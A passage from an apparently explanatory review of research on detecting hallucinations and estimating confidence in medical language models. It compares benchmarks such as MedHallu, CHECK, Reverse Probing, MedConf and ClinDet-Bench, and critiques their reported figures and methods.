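Pandit and colleagues used an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to write the false answers. They gave it the question, the true answer and the research abstract, and told it to write something similar to the true answer but wrong. The false answer had to be within 10% of the true answer's length, so that length would not give it away. Three other models then compared the two answers without access to the abstract. The researchers kept a false answer if at least one of these models chose it over the true one, and labelled it easy if one did, medium if two did and hard if all three did. A separate entailment check removed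 answers that meant the same as the true one. When repeated attempts failed, they kept the candidate closest to the true answer and labelled it easy.

The false answers fall into four types. About 76% misinterpret the question, and only 0.5% contain invented evidence, such as a clinical trial that never took place. The rest leave out essential information or describe a wrong biological mechanism. Some of these answers may contain no false statement. The paper's example of incomplete information is the reply "Penicillin kills bacteria" to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Incomplete answers were the hardest to detect. Qwen2-7B detected 54% of them, compared with 77% of those with invented evidence.

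The study's main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are false) with recall (the share of false answers that the model flags). The table gives F1 for all answers and for the hard ones, with and without the abstract. The two averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Judge | All, no abstract | Hard, no abstract | All, with abstract | Hard, with abstract |
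|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Average of nine general models (without GPT-4o) | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Average of four medical models | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

If half of the answers are false, as the pairing suggests, a judge that calls every answer false has an F1 of 0.67. Without the abstract, only GPT-4o beat that. Of the answers GPT-4o mini flagged, 77% were false, but it caught only about half of the false answers (calculated from the reported figures). With the abstract, most general models did well, so the reference text mattered more than the choice of model.

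Pandit and colleagues conclude that general models detect medical hallucinations better than models with extra medical training. Without the abstract, however, the difference is tiny, and the medical models did slightly better on hard cases. The closest comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Without the abstract, the medical version, UltraMedical, scored 0.62 and the general one 0.52, but the general one was slightly ahead with the abstract. The way false answers were selected also complicates the comparison. Each had to fool at least one of GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and all three were then tested as general models.

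Letting the judges reply "not sure" raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.74 to 0.80, but the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of the answers. A hospital relying on it would have to have a person check the other two-thirds. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a checker that rates risk from 1 to 5 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so reviewers can start with the riskiest answers. On 200 MedHallu samples, it had an AUROC of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.79, and it missed subtle, plausible errors more often than obvious ones.

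### Clinical databases and a trained classifier

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECK, which combines a classifier with a reference database of clinical trial summaries. A language model judges separately whether the database supports a statement and whether the database contradicts it. A statement counts as a fact if the database only supports it, and as a hallucination if the database only contradicts it. If the database does neither, the result is a "coverage gap". If it does both, the database or the judgement probably contains an error.

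Once trained, the classifier needs no database. Five open language models process the finished answer, and each assigns a probability to every token. The classifier uses the spread of these probabilities and the differences between models, on the theory that different models will assign similar probabilities to facts but not to invented details. If the database check and the classifier give different results for an answer, CHECK sends it to a human expert.

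The paper's most striking claim is that CHECK reduced hallucinations by Llama 3.3 70B from 31% to 0.3%. The researchers asked the model 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and varied the text it received:

| Text given to the model | Facts | Hallucinations | Coverage gaps | Judgement errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full trial record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
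| Prepared summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The improvement came from giving the model better information rather than from detecting its errors. The model had to guess how many patients a trial enrolled when it saw only a title, but with the summary it could copy the number from the same kind of text the judge used to grade it. Llama 3.3 70B also wrote the summaries and judged the answers, so a mistake in a summary could pass through all three stages unnoticed. Human reviewers checked samples of the summaries and judgements, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

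The classifier detected hallucinations in the clinical trial answers with an AUROC of 0.95. At its standard cut-off, however, it caught only 66% of the 82 hallucinations in the test set, and 21% of the answers it flagged were correct. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues trained it mainly on true answers written from summaries and false answers written from titles. It may therefore have partly learned to recognize which text the model had received, since answers written from titles are probably vaguer, whether or not they are wrong.

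The classifier also had an AUROC of 0.96 on disease descriptions based on the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large medical reference collection. GPT-4o wrote the false versions. When the researchers split the descriptions into single claims, the AUROC fell to 0.76. A paragraph has many tokens and may contain several errors, so it gives the classifier much more evidence than a single claim does. A reviewer deciding which sentence to check would therefore get less help from the classifier than the 0.96 suggests.

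On MedQA the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 for separating the right option from the three wrong ones, but a good model would never choose most of those wrong options. Its ranking of the answers GPT-4o actually gave is a better guide to practical use. GPT-4o was right more than 96% of the time in the 30% of questions with the lowest hallucination scores, and between 70% and 87% of the time across the 40% with the highest. The researchers had GPT-4o answer that highest 40% twelve more times with step-by-step reasoning and took a majority vote, and its accuracy on the whole set rose from 90.9% to 92.1%. In the abstract they credit CHECK with a gain of 5 points, but most of that came from step-by-step reasoning, which had already raised accuracy from 87.7% to 90.9%. The results table doesn't include voting on a random 40% of questions, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed.

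### Natural and manufactured errors

Scores on deliberately written errors depend heavily on how the errors were made. GPT-4o had an F1 of only 0.74 on MedHallu without the abstract. In a further test of CHECK, GPT-4o was right 96.2% of the time when asked whether answers to HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, contained hallucinations. The classifier raised this only to between 97.7% and 98.4%. A language model wrote the errors in both tests, but MedHallu mostly kept errors that another model had failed to detect, whereas GPT-4o wrote the HealthBench errors by rewriting its own answers.

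Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide the errors in such tests into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. Natural errors occur when a model does its ordinary task. Semi-natural errors are also a model's own mistakes, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding information. Synthetic errors are created deliberately, either by researchers or by a model following their instructions. The Llama 2 mistakes in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues were natural. Most of CHECK's clinical trial errors were semi-natural, because they came from answers based on a title alone. The false answers in MedHallu, and those that GPT-4o wrote for CHECK, were synthetic.

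Synthetic errors are easy to produce and already labeled, and researchers can choose how many of each type to include. But a detector may learn to spot traces of how the errors were made, such as a phrase that a model tends to use when told to write something false. Belikova and Rykov therefore warn that good results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. Natural errors take more work to collect because someone must find and label them.

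Papers do not use these terms consistently. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls 40 false answers from MedHallu "natural", although Qwen2.5-14B was instructed to write them. It contrasts them with 300 true statements into which a language model had inserted a single error each, such as the wrong gene or an invented survival time. The false words are known exactly for the inserted errors but are hard to identify in the MedHallu answers, because many of these reverse a study's conclusion. Three language models largely agreed on which words were wrong, but a human expert accepted only one of the 18 passages they had marked.

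Chen and colleagues also found that a method can detect errors relatively well without locating them reliably. Their own earlier detector, which splits text into simple statements about how two things are related, came second of five in detecting errors. But the statement it ranked as most suspicious contained the inserted error 39% of the time, compared with 36% for a statement picked at random. A simpler program that checked each clause against the evidence located the error 62% of the time, compared with 42% for a random clause.

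### Reading signals inside a model

A model's internal activity can also help predict its errors. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of four open models as they finished reading a medical question, before they answered. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The AUROC was 0.77 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, 0.80 for Meditron-7B, 0.81 for BioMistral-7B and 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B.

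These were natural errors, and the results are much better than those from the two Llama 2 models. However, unlike the methods in the 2024 benchmark, the probe learned from answers already labelled right or wrong. The study used four question sets, including a large, automatically generated part of PubMedQA. If the reported figures pool these sets, part of the probe's success may come from recognizing which set a question belongs to, since some sets are much easier than others. Changing the activity of the neurons that best predicted errors did not reliably make the models more accurate.

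Reverse Probing looks for errors in a text that already exists, whoever wrote it. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, applied it to summaries that tell patients what happened during a hospital stay. An open model reads the summary twice, once with the hospital record and once without. At each token, a program measures how the record changes the model's predictions. One such measure is pointwise mutual information:

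PMI = ln p_with − ln p_without

Suppose the summary mentions metoprolol, a heart drug. If the model gives that word a probability of 40% with the record and 2% without it, the PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0, which suggests that the record supports the word. If the probability is 2% in both cases, the PMI is 0, and the drug may have no basis in the record. Reverse Probing combines PMI-based and other measures, up to 454 for the smaller models and 886 for the largest. A classifier then learns from expert labels which patterns indicate unsupported text.

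The researchers used 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by language models. Two medical experts had marked every passage that the record did not support. These passages made up 7.3% of the tokens in the doctors' summaries and 2.1% in the models' summaries. All of them occurred naturally. An unsupported passage is not always false, since a doctor may know things about a patient that are missing from that part of the record.

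Because so few tokens are unsupported, a method can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Xiao and colleagues therefore rely on the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average precision as the cut-off is lowered to catch more unsupported tokens. Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the share of unsupported tokens, which is about 0.07 for the doctors' summaries and 0.02 for the models'. The table compares Reverse Probing with the best of eight baselines for each model.

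| Model reading the summary | Doctors' summaries, best baseline | Doctors' summaries, Reverse Probing | Models' summaries, best baseline | Models' summaries, Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
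| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Xiao and colleagues report in their conclusion that Reverse Probing did about 2.9 to 6.6 times as well as the strongest baselines, but that holds only for the doctors' summaries. On the models' summaries, which are closer to what a hospital using AI would need to check, the advantage ranged from about 2.1 times with BioMistral-7B to almost nothing with Llama 3.1 70B. Those results are also noisy, because each test had about 20 summaries of each kind and the models' summaries had just over one unsupported passage each.

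The baselines were at a disadvantage too. They came from general-purpose research, and Xiao and colleagues had to adapt them to text that the model had not written. For semantic entropy, they asked the model to explain each sentence ten times and measured how much the explanations varied. This gives each sentence a single score, so it cannot single out a wrong drug name within the sentence. Reverse Probing also learned directly from the experts' labels, whereas even the baseline with a trained probe learned to predict semantic entropy. None of the eight baselines involved asking a language model to compare the summary with the record, the approach that worked best on MedHallu.

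Reverse Probing is fast for a method that examines every token. It processed 100 summaries in about 17 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, while semantic entropy took seven to eight hours.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model that wrote the answer | What else it needs | Errors in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase Verification | Text only | A program that checks entailment | Natural |
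| Language model as judge (MedHallu) | Text only | A reference text, for good results | Synthetic |
| CHECK's database | Text only | A maintained database and a judge | Semi-natural |
| CHECK's classifier | Text only | Labelled answers and several open models | Semi-natural and synthetic |
| Linear probe | Internal activity | Labelled answers | Natural |
| Reverse Probing | Text only | The patient's record, expert labels and the internal activity of an open model | Natural |

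A hospital could use Reverse Probing or CHECK's classifier to check text from a commercial model, because the open models that read the text can run on the hospital's own machines. A linear probe works only on the model it was trained on, so the hospital would have to train a new one each time it changed models. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors, mostly on general tasks, and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results.

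Labelling often takes more resources than any other part of these methods. Two-phase Verification needs no labels to produce a score, but a hospital would need some graded answers to choose a cut-off. CHECK gets most of its training labels from its database and an automatic judge. This takes little human effort, but the judge's mistakes end up in the classifier's training data. Reverse Probing needs clinicians to compare every statement in a summary with the patient's record. Xiao and colleagues know of only two public collections of clinical summaries with such labels. They used both, which come from the same Boston hospital.

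## Estimating confidence when patient information is missing or ambiguous

Suppose a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and a model diagnoses appendicitis. This diagnosis may be uncertain because the model may lack information about the diseases involved, or because the symptoms also fit gastroenteritis and a urinary tract infection. A better model would remove the first kind of uncertainty, but the second can only be reduced by learning more about the patient, so even an excellent physician would ask more questions. If the patient then mentions watery diarrhoea, and a wife and daughter who fell ill after the same restaurant lunch, gastroenteritis becomes much more likely.

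Researchers call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from the case itself aleatoric. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives "Who won the championship in 2024?" as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because the answer depends on the sport. When patient information is missing or ambiguous, asking the patient one more question may resolve the uncertainty, so the usual textbook definition of aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible doesn't quite fit.

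Most uncertainty scores don't separate gaps in the model's medical knowledge from gaps in the patient's information. If ten sampled answers split between appendicitis and gastroenteritis, the model may lack medical knowledge, or it may have correctly treated both as possible given what it was told about the patient. A reference text can make up for missing medical knowledge, but only more information about the patient can resolve an ambiguous case.

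Vague questions also make the scores worse at finding errors. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 methods on five models, using 539 general-knowledge questions that each have a clear version and a version without key details. For the vague versions, only a request for clarification counted as correct. The main measure is 0 when a score picks answers to discard no better than chance and 1 when it picks them perfectly. On the clear questions alone, the methods averaged between 0.45 and 0.64. Adding the vague questions lowered the averages of all 16, to between 0.34 and 0.45. The uncertainty scores tended to fall when details were missing, although they should have risen.

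### Cases revealed in six stages

Ren and colleagues tested how confidence changes as a patient's information accumulates. They used 171 DDXPlus cases, which GPT-4.1 rewrote as conversations, 231 cases from MediTOD (a collection of annotated doctor–patient dialogues) and 181 MedQA questions with the answer options removed. The models first saw a single exchange or sentence from each case (labelled 1% in the paper), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the text. At each stage, the model gave a diagnosis and the researchers computed its confidence. Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line as the models saw more of the text.

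Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods on Llama 3.1: ten token scores, 13 agreement scores and four in which the model assesses its own answer. They ran only 11 of these on GPT-4.1, because they classed the other 16 as needing access to a model's internals. The table shows the AUROC of the method the paper lists as best in each group. The last column shows MedConf, the researchers' own method, which is explained below.

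| Model | Cases | Token score | Agreement | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1 | MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.1 | MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1 | DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1 | MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4.1 | MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

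Leaving MedConf aside, the methods ranked in the reverse order on the two sets of dialogues compared with MedQA. Stated confidence did best on the dialogues with both models, but worst on MedQA. With Llama 3.1, average token entropy did best on MedQA but no better than guessing on DDXPlus. Stated confidence led on the dialogues even though the researchers could choose from only a few versions of it, compared with 13 agreement scores.

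Ren and colleagues attribute the reversals to long medical names, which distort token scores, and to the uneven frequency of diseases, which distorts agreement. They did not test either explanation, for example by comparing diseases with long names to those with short names.

The researchers also measured how closely average confidence followed average accuracy across the six stages. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line. Simply asking the model for a confidence rating gave the most consistently high correlations, at 0.98 to 0.99 for GPT-4.1 and 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama 3.1. Sample consistency with GPT-4.1 reached 0.83 on MedQA but only 0.11 on DDXPlus. The study's "Top-k" prompt also did poorly on DDXPlus, at 0.27, but this result doesn't show whether considering alternative diagnoses helps, because the prompt asked for five guesses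 at the confidence rating rather than five candidate diagnoses.

Each of these correlations is calculated from only six points, one per stage. Ren and colleagues do not state this, but their p-values are exactly what six points would give, such as 0.059 for a correlation of 0.794. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's 0.87 on DDXPlus runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.99. Stated confidence did well with both models on all three data sets, which is better evidence than any single correlation.

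### Rising confidence can still be useless

Even a perfect correlation between average confidence and accuracy across stages would not show that a confidence score can find errors. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 10% to 60% over the six stages, in steps of ten points, while its confidence rises from 70% to 95%, in steps of five, with every patient at the same stage getting the same confidence. The correlation is exactly 1, but the AUROC within each stage is 0.5 because the score doesn't distinguish between patients at that stage. The model also overstates its accuracy by 35 to 60 points, depending on the stage.

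Pooling the stages would hide the poor discrimination. Late answers are both more confident and more often right, so the AUROC over all six stages is 0.71, even though the score never separates two patients at the same stage. Ren and colleagues do not say whether they pooled the stages. If they did, each AUROC in the table partly measures how well the score separates early answers from late ones, which a hospital could do by checking the length of the record.

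Their results show that a method can have a higher correlation than another but worse discrimination. For GPT-4.1 on DDXPlus, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.989 and an AUROC of 0.682, while MedConf had a correlation of 0.936 and an AUROC of 0.795. Ren and colleagues also treat a high correlation as a sign of good calibration, but they report no ECE or Brier score. A high correlation doesn't establish good calibration, because subtracting 30 points from every confidence score would leave the correlation unchanged.

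*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also measured calibration, but not on medical cases. In one of its games, a model guesses a secret object from a growing list of answers to yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 8B was right 25% of the time. Its stated confidence after step-by-step reasoning rose more steadily than any other score, but differed from its accuracy by 64 points on average. Sample consistency rose less steadily but was off by 18 points.

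Zhang and colleagues also asked the model whether the clues so far were sufficient to show that its guess was the only correct answer, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence score. This directly targets uncertainty that comes from the case itself, since even a correct guess should get low confidence while other answers still fit the clues. In a second game, about cities, this score rose far more steadily than the others and responded more to real clues than to filler such as "Is this a valid hint?" However, it still differed from the model's accuracy by 35 points.

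### How MedConf works

MedConf applies a similar idea to diagnosis by comparing the patient's information with a checklist for the disease. For the patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it works as follows:

1. The model makes a diagnosis, here appendicitis.
2. A search program looks up "appendicitis" in a collection of research abstracts, textbooks and Wikipedia articles, and returns the 15 passages that match best.
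3. The model turns these passages into a list of diagnostic criteria and rates each one strong, moderate or weak.
4. The model marks each criterion as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has reported, and quotes the evidence.
5. The model considers the marks and ratings together and states a confidence from 0 to 100.

In the paper's example, the patient's nausea supports a strong criterion and the fever supports a moderate one. Two strong criteria (pain in the lower right abdomen and tenderness there on examination) are missing, as are a blood test and a scan. The model's stated confidence was 30 with the checklist and 60 without it. For the same diagnosis, the mean token probability was 76%, and ten of 15 sampled answers agreed (67%).

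No fixed formula combines the criteria, so the model still outputs the confidence directly, though with much better preparation. The checklist also covers only the disease the model has already chosen, so MedConf never compares how well another disease, such as gastroenteritis, would fit the same patient.

MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons in the table. Its lead over the next-best method listed ranged from 0.023 to 0.113 and averaged about 0.05. The paper's text gives a range of 0.030 to 0.126, which does not match the table. With about 200 cases in each set, the smallest lead could easily be due to chance, but the largest, for GPT-4.1 on DDXPlus, is more convincing.

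To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time, using Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.772 |
| Without the structured format | 0.688 |
| Without retrieved passages | 0.670 |
| Without the list of criteria | 0.657 |
| Without importance ratings | 0.639 |

The full MedConf method has an AUROC of 0.772 in the table that tests removing each part, but 0.722 in the main comparison for the same model and data, so one figure is probably a misprint. If 0.722 is right, each part contributes 0.05 less than the table shows. Either way, removing any one part brought MedConf's AUROC close to or below the 0.670 of a plain confidence rating, so the gain seems to depend on the whole procedure. With 171 cases, differences of a few hundredths between the reduced versions mean little.

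MedConf was also more stable than a plain rating. When one or two exchanges from the conversation were repeated in different words, which adds no information, the confidence score for a patient typically varied by about 12% of its average with MedConf and 48% with the plain rating.

In a further test, a program kept questioning a simulated patient until the model's confidence passed a cut-off.

| Score that ends the questioning | Average utterances | Right diagnoses |
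|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Sample consistency | 18.0 | 30% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |

Mean token probability was high from the start, so the program stopped too early. MedConf reached the same accuracy as stated confidence with about 30% fewer utterances. However, the paper doesn't give the cut-offs or the number of consultations. A lower cut-off might have shortened the conversations that used stated confidence, with little loss of accuracy.

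### When a model should decline to answer

Other studies give the model a way to decline. Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed no clinical detail from their 500 MedMCQA questions, although their title refers to "missing clinical information". In one experiment they added warnings, ranging from a note that some details "may be incomplete" to a statement that the information might be insufficient to diagnose with certainty. Average stated confidence fell only from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 81% to 80% for GPT-5. Keeping nearly the same confidence was reasonable because the questions were as complete as before and the models' accuracy barely changed, though the researchers call it a failure to respond to uncertainty.

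The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right. The cut-off for a confident error is again 80%.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 87% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 100% | 76% |
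| GPT-5 | 19% | 69% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 96% | 83% |

GPT-5 declined to answer half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors. When GPT-5 picked a wrong option, its confidence was at least 80% in about 23% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A hospital would prefer GPT-4o if it only counted refusals, but GPT-5 if it sends low-confidence answers to a physician.

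The wording of the new option may have discouraged some models from choosing it. The correct answer had been removed from the list, but the question still contained everything needed to work it out. A model that knew the answer might have chosen "none of the above", but it had no reason to call the information insufficient.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to find and delete the facts needed to answer questions from MedQA and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. It measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, by counting how many options a model needed in its set to include the right one 90% of the time. Deleting key facts enlarged these sets less than adding an option to decline did. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and Qwen models declined slightly less often with their reasoning mode on.

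Human reviewers then checked some of the altered questions and judged that declining was appropriate for 77.6% of them. The model declined only 13.2% of the questions it should have. When it did decline, it was right 71.4% of the time, less than the 77.6% expected from declining at random. Machcha and colleagues nevertheless take the 71.4% as a sign that the model rarely declines unnecessarily. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, in which the model declined seven times, five of them correctly. If so, the sample is too small to show much beyond how seldom the model declined.

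A model can sometimes answer a clinical question even when patient information is missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) shows this with clinical scoring systems such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75 each count for one point, and an earlier stroke counts for two. A total of two or more means high risk. If a patient has had a stroke, the risk is high even if their blood pressure is unknown. If the only known risk factor is diabetes and the blood pressure is missing, the risk category can't be determined.

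In general, the missing items matter only if they could move the total across the threshold T:

S_min < T ≤ S_max

Here S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals the known facts allow. The researchers wrote 94 cases from 16 scoring systems and tested each model only on the systems it could explain correctly. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the eight models when given the plain prompt.

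| Model | Complete cases | Incomplete but settled | Incomplete and open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| o3-pro | 100% | 97% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% |

The models usually failed by giving a verdict on open cases. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 recognized 57% of these cases. In 102 of the 125 errors that all eight models made with that prompt, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item. A prompt that urged caution helped further, but sometimes reduced accuracy on settled cases. With it, Llama 4 Maverick recognized 86% of open cases, up from 64% with the plain prompt, but its accuracy on settled cases fell from 81% to 62%. Asking the models to check their own answers did not help.

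These results also suggest that MedConf's score may be too low when the known facts already settle the diagnosis, because the score falls whenever a criterion is missing. The importance ratings should reduce this problem, but Ren and colleagues did not test such cases separately.

### Detecting vague questions before answering

A model could also check whether the question is ambiguous before it writes anything. *From Answers to Interpretations* argues for this approach in general, because varied answers may come from the model's ignorance or from an unclear question. *Mind the Ambiguity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops a medical version.

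CV-MedBench is a test set of ambiguous medical questions built from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA. GPT-4o rewrote each clear question by leaving out context, using vaguer words or adding a slight contradiction. One original question is about a woman 22 weeks pregnant who has had burning on urination for a day, and it includes her temperature, blood pressure and examination findings. The vague version is about the best way to help when "a pregnant woman feels pain while urinating". Two reviewers checked 200 rewritten questions and found that at least 96% were ambiguous.

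The researchers then trained a linear probe for each of four open models to recognize vague questions, using a few hundred pairs of clear and vague questions. The probes are like those in the previous section that predicted wrong answers. Each probe takes the activity of one layer at the last token of the prompt and returns a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 triggers a request for clarification.

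The AUROCs in the next table measure how well each score separates vague questions from clear ones, not wrong answers from right ones. The best baseline is the highest AUROC among six baseline methods, which include semantic entropy, token scores and asking the model how clear the question is. The probe's training data included no MedExQA questions.

| Model | Probe, MedQA | Best baseline, MedQA | Probe, MedExQA | Best baseline, MedExQA |
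|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| BioMistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples of this task and the baselines did not. Most baselines measure doubt about the answer, which can be high for a clear but difficult question. GPT-4o's rewritten questions also tend to be shorter and plainer than the originals and to contain fewer numbers, so the probe's near-perfect results may come partly from recognizing that style. Liu and colleagues did not test whether classifying the questions by length would work nearly as well.

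They also tested whether clarification improves answers. When the probe flagged a vague question, they replaced it with the clear original, as if the patient had supplied every missing detail. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.8 to 17.5 points depending on the model and test set. But every question in this test was vague, so no request for clarification could be unnecessary. A system that always asked for clarification would probably have done at least as well. Real patients may also not know the missing details.

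Answering a question with the probe took about 1.2 seconds, compared with 10 to 26 seconds for semantic entropy. However, the probe assesses only the wording of a question. It might classify a precise description of stomach pain, nausea and a temperature of 37.8 °C as clear, even though the diagnosis is still uncertain.

### What each study counts as the right response

The studies reward different behaviour, so a model or method that does well in one may do badly in another.

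| Study | What the model lacks | Response that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Later parts of the case | Low confidence if the diagnosis is wrong |
| Zhang and colleagues | Later clues | Confidence that rises with the clues and matches accuracy |
| Tahermazandarani and colleagues | The correct option | Choosing "insufficient information" |
| Machcha and colleagues | Key clinical details | Declining when a physician would |
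| Watanabe and colleagues | Items in a clinical score | Declining only if the items could change the result |
| Liu and colleagues | Details or precise wording | Asking for clarification |

Ren and colleagues argue that confidence should depend on whether the information is sufficient as well as on whether the diagnosis is right, but the AUROC in their benchmark counts only whether the diagnosis is right. If the patient with stomach pain does turn out to have appendicitis, MedConf's cautious confidence score of 30 lowers its AUROC, and an unjustified 95 would have raised it.

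Missing or ambiguous patient information also limits the AUROC a model can reach. Suppose that, of 100 patients who report the same three symptoms, 40 have appendicitis, 35 have gastroenteritis and 25 have a urinary tract infection. A model that sees only those symptoms does best by diagnosing appendicitis every time with 40% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. No score computed from those symptoms alone could have a higher AUROC, so telling these patients apart requires asking another question or running a test.

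## Whether rankings hold across domains, specialties and question types

Researchers usually develop uncertainty methods on general questions, such as trivia, so a method with good published results may not be the best choice for a hospital. For example, Testoni and Calixto report in the March 2026 version of their clinical study that the token score G-NLL did poorly on medical questions "despite good performance reported on non-clinical QA". But harder questions could lower every method's AUROC without changing which one is best, in which case a hospital could still use the general rankings to choose a method.

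### Rankings on general questions

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) compared about 30 methods using LM-Polygraph, a software package that computes uncertainty scores. They tested the methods on CoQA (conversations about a passage), TriviaQA (trivia), GSM8K (school maths) and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam set covering many subjects, including medicine and law. They did not report separate results for the medical questions.

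Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A is the area under a curve that plots the average quality of the remaining answers as a reviewer discards the least certain ones. A PRR of 0 means a score is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it is perfect. The table shows the PRR of four scores with Mistral 7B. "Average similarity", which the paper calls the degree matrix method, compares every pair of sampled answers with an entailment program and averages the results.

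| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Perplexity | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

Average similarity did best on conversational questions (CoQA) and trivia (TriviaQA), but the token scores did better on MMLU. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that very short answers chosen from a few options leave little variety for agreement scores to measure. The ranking of stated confidence also depended on the dataset. With GPT-4o-mini, a two-step Top-K prompt had a higher PRR than average similarity on MMLU (0.44 against 0.30), but a lower one on TriviaQA (0.48 against 0.58) and CoQA (0.19 against 0.34).

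Answer length had an even larger effect. For replies of one or two characters, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.71 and average similarity had a PRR of 0.64. For replies of more than 210 characters, sequence likelihood had a PRR of 0.26 and average similarity had a PRR of 0.63. The short and long replies also came from different tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on newer models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3. Average similarity and a related agreement score did best overall on trivia, maths and programming. The results again depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

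### The same methods on general and medical questions

A fair test of the claim uses the same methods, models, answer format and grading for both kinds of question. *Why Don't You Know?* also recommends keeping answers similar in length. Comparing a trivia result from one paper with a medical result from another meets none of these conditions, and Belikova and Rykov warn that the two papers may define hallucination differently.

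*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* comes closest to a fair test. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (questions about biomedical research) and MedicalQA, which contains MedQA and MedMCQA questions without their answer options. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered in free text, and a language model graded the answers.

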